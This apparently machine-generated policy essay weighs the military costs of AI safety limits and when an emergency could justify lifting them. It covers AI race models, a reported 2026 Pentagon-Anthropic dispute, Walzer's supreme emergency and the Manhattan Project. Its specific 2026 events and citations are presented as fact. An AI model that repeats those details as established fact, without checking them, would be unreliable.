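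Restraint also depends on how quickly each side can see what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. At moderate risk, either racing or restraint can last, and at high risk only restraint can. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain at moderate risk. If safety advances at half the top speed of development and a firm can hide its work for six months, it can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

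Some developers have publicly favoured mutual restraint. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. These statements suggest that they care about more than winning, although a slowdown is easy to support while nobody has agreed to one.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely more on threats than on trust. They argue that a state that tried to dominate others through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Data centres are vulnerable. According to Clancy and Naugle, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1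 March 2026. But a secret project would be harder to find than a large building, and a state could mistake a commercial project for a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors write that AI-enabled weapons, and careful use of AI in command and control, are "increasingly essential" to military strength. They include keeping "meaningful human control" over AI-assisted command as part of building that strength, so in their view keeping up with a rival does not require giving up that control.

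### What each military limit costs

All these games are about building superintelligence, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about using existing models. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a March 2026 commentary from the Indian think tank Takshashila, said that the most likely military uses of such models were work with text, code, analysis and simulations. It called both sides' positions "somewhat performative" compared with those uses. The war with Iran supports this view, since the Pentagon used Claude throughout the first weeks of bombing while both of Anthropic's bans were still in its contract.

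A safety limit that is a small disadvantage against a rival today might become a larger one as models improve. A useful assessment of each limit would consider the size of that disadvantage, who would bear the risk if the limit were lifted, and whether the rival could tell if it had been. A rival that can see restraint can reciprocate or exploit it.

| Limit | Cost in strength against a rival | Who bears the risk without it | Whether a rival can see it |
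|---|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of citizens | Very small | The country's own people | Sometimes, but the rival has little reason to respond |
| A human decision on each attack | Small when there is time, large when seconds count | Civilians nearby and friendly troops | Rarely |
| No offensive cyber operations | Large | Civilians in any connected country | Rarely |
| A human decision on any use of nuclear weapons | Small if the country's weapons can survive a first strike | Everyone | Only through statements and inspections |

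### Surveillance at home

Watching its own citizens does little to help a country defeat a foreign army. The best military argument for it is that it might uncover spies and saboteurs, but searching a whole population for a few people produces mostly false alarms. If there were 1,000 foreign agents among 340 million Americans, a system that flagged 99 percent of the agents and only 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 990 agents and about 340,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1 in 300 of those flagged would be agents. Investigators could narrow the list, but they can already seek warrants against particular suspects without a mass search.

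Americans would bear nearly all the risk of lifting this limit. China's surveillance of Chinese citizens does not make American surveillance of Americans more useful against China. China would also be unlikely to relax its surveillance just because the United States showed restraint. Competition therefore gives almost no reason to lift the limit. Katzke and Futerman's warning about power at home is a reason to keep it, because a government that used AI to control its own people would damage the democracy it was competing to protect.

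### Autonomous weapons when seconds count

The race argument is strongest when a person cannot decide fast enough. Suppose 200 attack drones reach a warship within one minute. Five operators who each need five seconds to approve a shot can approve 60 shots in that time. If 90 percent of the shots hit, the operators stop 54 drones and 146 get through. An equally accurate system that fires without approval stops 180 and lets 20 through. A navy that insisted on approving each shot could therefore lose a ship that a rival without that rule would save.

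Jamming creates a similar problem for attackers. If 100 drones need permission to strike and the enemy cuts the radio links of 70, only 30 can attack. A rival whose drones choose their own targets could still attack with all 100. Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but cables limit their range and can break. The worry about such a rival is realistic, because Russia may already have a drone that finds its own targets.

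These cases justify lifting only some limits. The ship's captain could switch on automatic fire for a few minutes, only against incoming drones and missiles, and keep the power to stop it. Pentagon policy already exempts some such defensive weapons from its special senior review. Since the drones have nobody on board, a ban on lethal autonomous warfare might not cover shooting them down. Attacking an inhabited town is different, because the attacker can often wait and the people at risk include civilians who have no say in the decision.

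Automatic defences can also kill the wrong people. In 2003, during the Iraq war, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The batteries had misidentified the friendly aircraft as enemies, so faster firing would not have helped.

The case for speed is also weaker for frontier models than for autonomous weapons in general. Large models usually run in data centres, which a jammed drone cannot contact, and they can take seconds to answer. A small onboard program that recognises tanks or incoming missiles is often a better tool. Lifting the ban on using Claude in such weapons might therefore add little, although smaller and faster models could change this.

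A rival can hardly tell from outside whether a drone waits for permission, and the drone's owner could change that with a software update. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden progress suggests that mutual restraint would be fragile. Unless inspectors could examine the software, each side would have to judge the limit mainly by the disadvantages it creates and the harms it prevents on its own side.

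### Offensive cyber operations

A complete ban on using frontier models for cyber attacks would probably put a country at a real disadvantage. The UK's AI Security Institute found that one model could take over a hardened test network for about $168, and a rival would be unlikely to give up a tool that cheap. But the 2026 dispute was not about such a ban, because Anthropic's rules for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations.

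Limits on how an agent carries out an attack are more practical. Officers could give it a list of permitted targets and require a person to approve any step that destroys data or shuts down equipment. In the institute's tests the model's median time was 15.4 hours, so a half-hour wait for approval would add about 3 percent. Stopping an attack already in progress might not leave time to wait, so commanders might approve certain steps in advance.

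Without such controls, civilians far from the intended target could suffer. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, disrupted British hospitals. Rivals seldom see each other's preparations for cyber attacks, so a country cannot count on them to match its restraint. But a country gives up so little by keeping its own agents away from hospitals that it can do so without a promise from others.

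### Nuclear command

A country whose submarines can survive a nuclear attack loses little by requiring a human to decide whether to retaliate. Missiles may arrive within minutes of a warning, which seems to favour automating the decision, but such a country can wait to find out whether the warning is real and still retaliate. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false.

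The limit would be a greater disadvantage to a country that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might one day reveal where submarines are hiding, which would put more countries in that position. Those countries would be safer making their weapons harder to destroy than relying on a faster computer, because an automatic system could start a war by mistake.

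Everyone would bear that risk, including the country's rivals, so lifting this limit comes closest to the shared disaster in the formal games. Each nuclear power also has a selfish reason to want the others to keep people in charge. No power can inspect all of the others' software, but if it believes the others are keeping people in charge, it gains almost nothing by handing its own decision to a machine.

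## Whether an emergency can justify lifting safety limits

A navy that requires a person to approve every shot could lose a ship in a drone attack. A government that wants to lift such a limit can therefore point to a real danger. But the limit also protects people, such as civilians near a battle or citizens at home. The best-known account of when danger can override such protection comes from Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He called this situation a "supreme emergency", using Winston Churchill's phrase.

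### Walzer's two conditions

Walzer holds that armies must not deliberately attack civilians. He thinks a country may break this rule only if the danger it faces meets two conditions:

- The danger is imminent, and the country has no other means of fighting and winning.
- Defeat would be a catastrophe "of an unusual and horrifying kind", such as the enslavement or massacre of a people.

A terrible but distant danger does not qualify, and neither does an imminent but ordinary defeat. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* summarises Walzer's argument as also requiring that the country itself be the victim of aggression.

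Walzer's example is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942, after Germany had defeated France. Britain could attack Germany only with bombers, which could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. A 1941 study found that about two thirds of the aircraft sent attacked their targets, and that only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Walzer thinks Britain could justify bombing cities if this was the only way to avoid a much higher risk of a Nazi victory. He still regards the bombing as a crime, and thinks the leaders who ordered it had to accept the guilt.

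By July 1942, Churchill had acknowledged that the Soviet and American war efforts had opened other ways to win. Britain kept bombing cities until the spring of 1945, and by Walzer's account most of the German civilians killed in these raids died after the emergency was over.

Removing a term from a software contract is far less serious than bombing a city, so not every limit needs conditions as strict as Walzer's. His conditions suit limits that protect people's rights, such as a ban on mass surveillance or a rule that keeps weapons from attacking civilians.

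### Why critics reject the exception

Any state at war can claim to face a supreme emergency. In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy (2004) points out that Serbs could have argued in the 1990s that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to massacre and expulsion. He doesn't find the argument plausible, but he thinks Walzer's account leaves room for it. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Waldron considers whether a country's enemies could use the idea too. If American fear of Chinese AI justified lifting the safety limits on American models, the same reasoning would justify China in lifting its own, and both countries could end up in more danger.

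*Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer's exception as narrow and consistent with the rest of his theory. People also make false claims of self-defence, but that doesn't make self-defence always wrong. However, a court can examine a claim of self-defence, whereas a government at war usually judges its own claim of emergency.

Bellamy also disputes that Britain had no alternative in 1940. Senior officers in the Royal Air Force had favoured bombing enemy cities since 1918. One officer, John Slessor, argued in lectures between 1931 and 1934 that aircraft should attack an enemy army's supply lines and headquarters instead. If the air force had followed his advice, it would have had more options in 1940. The bombing was also not very effective, since German production in July 1944 was more than three times its February 1942 level. Like the air force, an army that buys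 only weapons that work without human approval will have no alternative to using them in a crisis.

### Rivalry as a permanent emergency

Competition with China does not currently meet the imminence condition. It has gone on for years, no attack is under way, and the United States has many other means of defence. *The Internal Morality of Criminal Law* explains that the law of self-defence requires an imminent attack because a more distant one may never come, and killing to prevent it would then be needless. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival will attack within ten years. If a country lifts a safety limit now, the people the limit protected will certainly lose that protection, and there is a 90 percent chance that the loss will be needless.

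Supporters of lifting limits early can answer that armies need time to adopt new systems, as the slow replacement of Claude showed. But a country can build and test an autonomous weapon in peacetime without permitting its use, and it can write down in advance when it would permit that use.

A better answer comes from Walzer's own chapter on nuclear weapons. He wrote that since 1945, "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition." Most disadvantages in war are partial, and a country can compensate for them. But a country without a nuclear threat of its own has no defence against a nuclear-armed enemy. Walzer therefore reluctantly accepted deterrence, although he thought it immoral to threaten to kill millions of innocent people.

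Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI could create a similar disadvantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares fighting a country with vastly better AI to "a war between humans and mice". He also fears that a lead could become permanent, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. If he is right, a country that waits until an attack is imminent will act too late. This is a serious argument for staying ahead in building AI, and Amodei uses it to oppose selling advanced chips to China. It gives much less support to lifting limits on use, because spying on Americans does not help keep the United States ahead. Walzer also defended only the threat of nuclear retaliation, and thought that carrying it out would be an act of pure destruction.

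Walzer argues that a supreme emergency has to come from what the enemy will do. American officials defended the bombing of Hiroshima by saying that it had prevented a far greater slaughter. He replied that the United States itself would have carried out much of that slaughter, by invading Japan and continuing to burn its cities. A government that speeds up an AI race therefore can't use the danger it has created to justify lifting safety limits.

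### Amodei's rule

In the same essay, Amodei proposed a rule that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The rule had no exception for emergencies. He published the essay on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), a month before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

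Amodei points out that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that these people sometimes refuse to do something cruel. AI could replace many of them. Democracies have laws to stop their armed forces and intelligence agencies from acting against citizens, but a government that needed only a few people to operate its AI might get round those laws more easily.

He treats mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home as "entirely illegitimate". He suggests that existing law leaves gaps, and that the US government could probably, for example, record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution and use AI to infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and for AI advice on strategy, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. His main fear about the weapons is that a handful of people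 could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may have to help oversee the weapons.

Anthropic's two limits follow this reasoning fairly closely. In the 26 February statement rejecting the Pentagon's terms, Amodei said that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the statement.

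People who want fewer limits can object that the rule restricts democracies too much. During the Second World War, Britain censored letters, detained people without trial and postponed a general election. These measures made it more like its enemy for a while, but its democracy recovered. Walzer recalls that British voters removed Churchill from office in July 1945, during the Potsdam conference on the future of Germany. A strict ban on resembling an autocracy would have ruled out these wartime measures. The objection is weaker against Amodei's two absolute bans, because domestic mass surveillance and propaganda do little to defeat a foreign army.

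People who fear an arms race can object that the rule allows too much. Amodei writes that at some level democracies can only respond to autocratic threats by trying to "match and outclass them militarily". He also wants their intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to speed up China's own programme, and formal models of AI races suggest that hostility makes both sides take more risks. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complains that Amodei's essay implicitly assumes AI progress will mostly stop once AI reaches the level Amodei calls "geniuses in a datacenter". If progress continues, the systems democracies build to stay ahead could become more dangerous than the autocracies.

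Amodei acknowledged the tension. He hoped chip controls would delay autocracies by a few years, which democracies could use to build AI more carefully. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was calling for a slowdown.

Amodei's rule also does little to protect foreigners. A democracy could kill civilians abroad with a careless targeting system without treating its own citizens any worse. Walzer's principle protects civilians of any nationality, so a country that adopted Amodei's rule would still need a separate rule for targeting.

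### Who declares an emergency and how it ends

*Emergency Politics After Globalization* discusses the German jurist Carl Schmitt's claim that "sovereign is he who decides on the exception". Schmitt, who later defended Hitler's rule, thought emergencies reveal who really holds power. John Locke had earlier argued that rulers could act outside the law for the public good, but *Contracting for Catastrophe* objects that he did not convincingly explain who would judge whether they were doing so. An agency that wants to use a model should therefore not decide for itself that an emergency permits it.

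An exception also needs an end. *Public Health Emergencies and Constitutionalism Before COVID-19* notes that legal definitions usually treat emergencies as temporary, because a permanent emergency would become normal life. Britain's bombing shows that a government might continue an emergency measure after its justification runs out. It is safer for the limit to return automatically on a fixed date unless someone outside the executive renews the permission to lift it.

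Governments can settle much of this before an emergency. *Science and policy in extremis*, a study of Britain's response to COVID-19, argues that countries would ideally have agreed plans for major risks in advance, so that they never had to improvise in a mass emergency.

### Missiles too fast for human approval

Suppose an enemy fires 40 ballistic missiles at a city, and the defenders have two minutes to approve their shots, which is three seconds per missile. The safety limit in question requires a human to decide on each attack.

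The danger is imminent, but the defenders do not need Walzer's exception, because shooting down a missile violates nobody's rights. The people at risk are the passengers of any airliner that the system mistakes for a missile. A narrow exception to the safety limits could allow automatic fire only within a defined area, and only at objects moving far faster than any airliner. It should not extend to an automatic counterattack on the launch site, where people are likely to be present.

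Because nobody can consult a legislature in two minutes, elected officials would have to set the conditions for automatic fire in advance, and the officer on duty would decide when they were met. Automatic fire could switch off after 30 minutes unless the officer renewed it, and the armed forces would report each use to Congress afterwards. A developer could write this exception into its usage policy before selling the model and still keep its general ban on autonomous weapons.

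### An invasion of an ally

Suppose an autocracy sends an invasion fleet against an island democracy and jams the radio links to the defenders' drones. The defenders want the drones to choose their own targets, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons would forbid. Amodei writes that such weapons "would likely be key to defending Taiwan".

The invasion is imminent, but whether it threatens a horrifying enough catastrophe is debatable. Walzer counts the survival and freedom of political communities among the highest values of international society. But he considers wartime Japan's conquests a more ordinary kind of expansion than Nazi Germany's. The island's government would have a better claim to an emergency than an American president, because the United States would not itself face conquest.

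An exception that applied only at sea would avoid much of the difficulty. The defenders could close an area to civilian ships and let drones attack warships and landing craft there without human approval. The drones would still need approval to attack soldiers in coastal towns, where most of the civilians at risk would be islanders. The island's elected government should therefore have to ask for the exception, and the president would approve it for American weapons.

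The exception to the safety limits could lapse after 60 days unless Congress voted to continue it, and would end sooner if the fleet withdrew. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president generally has to end fighting that Congress has not authorised after 60 days. Allies that bought enough anti-ship missiles and jam-resistant radios in peacetime might not need the exception.

### Surveillance at home during a war

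Suppose saboteurs attack three electricity substations in one night during the same war. An intelligence agency wants a frontier model to search the location records, purchases and messages of everyone in the United States, which would break a ban on mass surveillance. More attacks may be imminent, but they would rarely threaten the country's survival, and investigators have other ways to find the culprits.

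A court could let investigators search only for phones that were near all three substations that night. If 4,000 phones were near each one, perhaps six were near all three, and investigators could seek warrants for the owners of those six. They would have to delete the other records.

American law already contains temporary exceptions of this kind. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the attorney general can approve emergency surveillance but must apply to a special court within seven days. After Congress declares war, the president can authorise electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence without a court order for up to 15 days. These provisions do not cover data that agencies buy, but Congress could create similar exceptions for AI searches.

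A time limit protects people less from surveillance than from autonomous weapons, because an agency can keep its files after its permission to compile them expires, unless someone makes it delete them. Some of those files may be about the journalists, judges and members of Congress who should decide whether the emergency is over. An absolute ban on mass surveillance is therefore easier to defend than an absolute ban on autonomous weapons, provided investigators can still make targeted searches.

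### The scientists who feared a German bomb

The case for emergency powers also depends on officials being right about the threat. Many scientists joined the work on the first atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Scientists in Germany had split uranium in 1938, and many people thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined Los Alamos in 1944, said in the museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* that this fear was his only reason for working on the bomb.

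Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, traces how the fear faded:

| Date | What the Allies thought |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | The physicist Arthur Compton warns that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943 |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German project is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, who runs the American project, refuses to treat this as final |
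| June 1944 | War Secretary Henry Stimson describes the race with Germany in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, who leads the scientific search in Europe, finds that Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to get one soon |
| Spring 1945 | The Allies capture the remaining German scientists and materials, which seems to convince Groves |

Compton had no intelligence about the German work. He reasonably assumed that German scientists knew as much as American ones, but his warning also helped his own campaign to speed up the American project. According to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. The Americans had begun to speed up their project that same year.

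Rotblat asked to leave once it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, he says security officers had compiled a file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. Their chief admitted the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was going. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, though Wellerstein notes that other factors may have contributed.

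Rotblat recalled that most of the colleagues who shared his concerns stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. The majority of scientists did not share his concerns and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Saving lives in the war with Japan was a serious reason to stay, but it was a new one, because the scientists had started work to deter a German bomb. The United States used the bomb against Japan, which did not have one.

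A duty based on a rival's progress should last only as long as there is good evidence of that progress. The scientists' fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942 but had little basis by the end of 1944. But Groves wanted every doubt removed before he would disregard the possibility, which nobody could do until Germany was defeated. Wellerstein observes that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves. Secrecy made the problem worse, because the one scientist who acted on the new evidence could not discuss it with the others.

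The comparison with China is imperfect, because tests have shown that Chinese models are capable and perhaps only months behind American ones. As of 2026, there is less support for the assumption that China's armed forces use them without limits. A developer that supplies the Pentagon because of that assumption should decide in advance what evidence would change its mind, check for it regularly, and keep the right to renegotiate or leave. Changing its mind would have less effect under an "any lawful use" clause, because the military could keep using the model for other purposes while the contract lasts, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.
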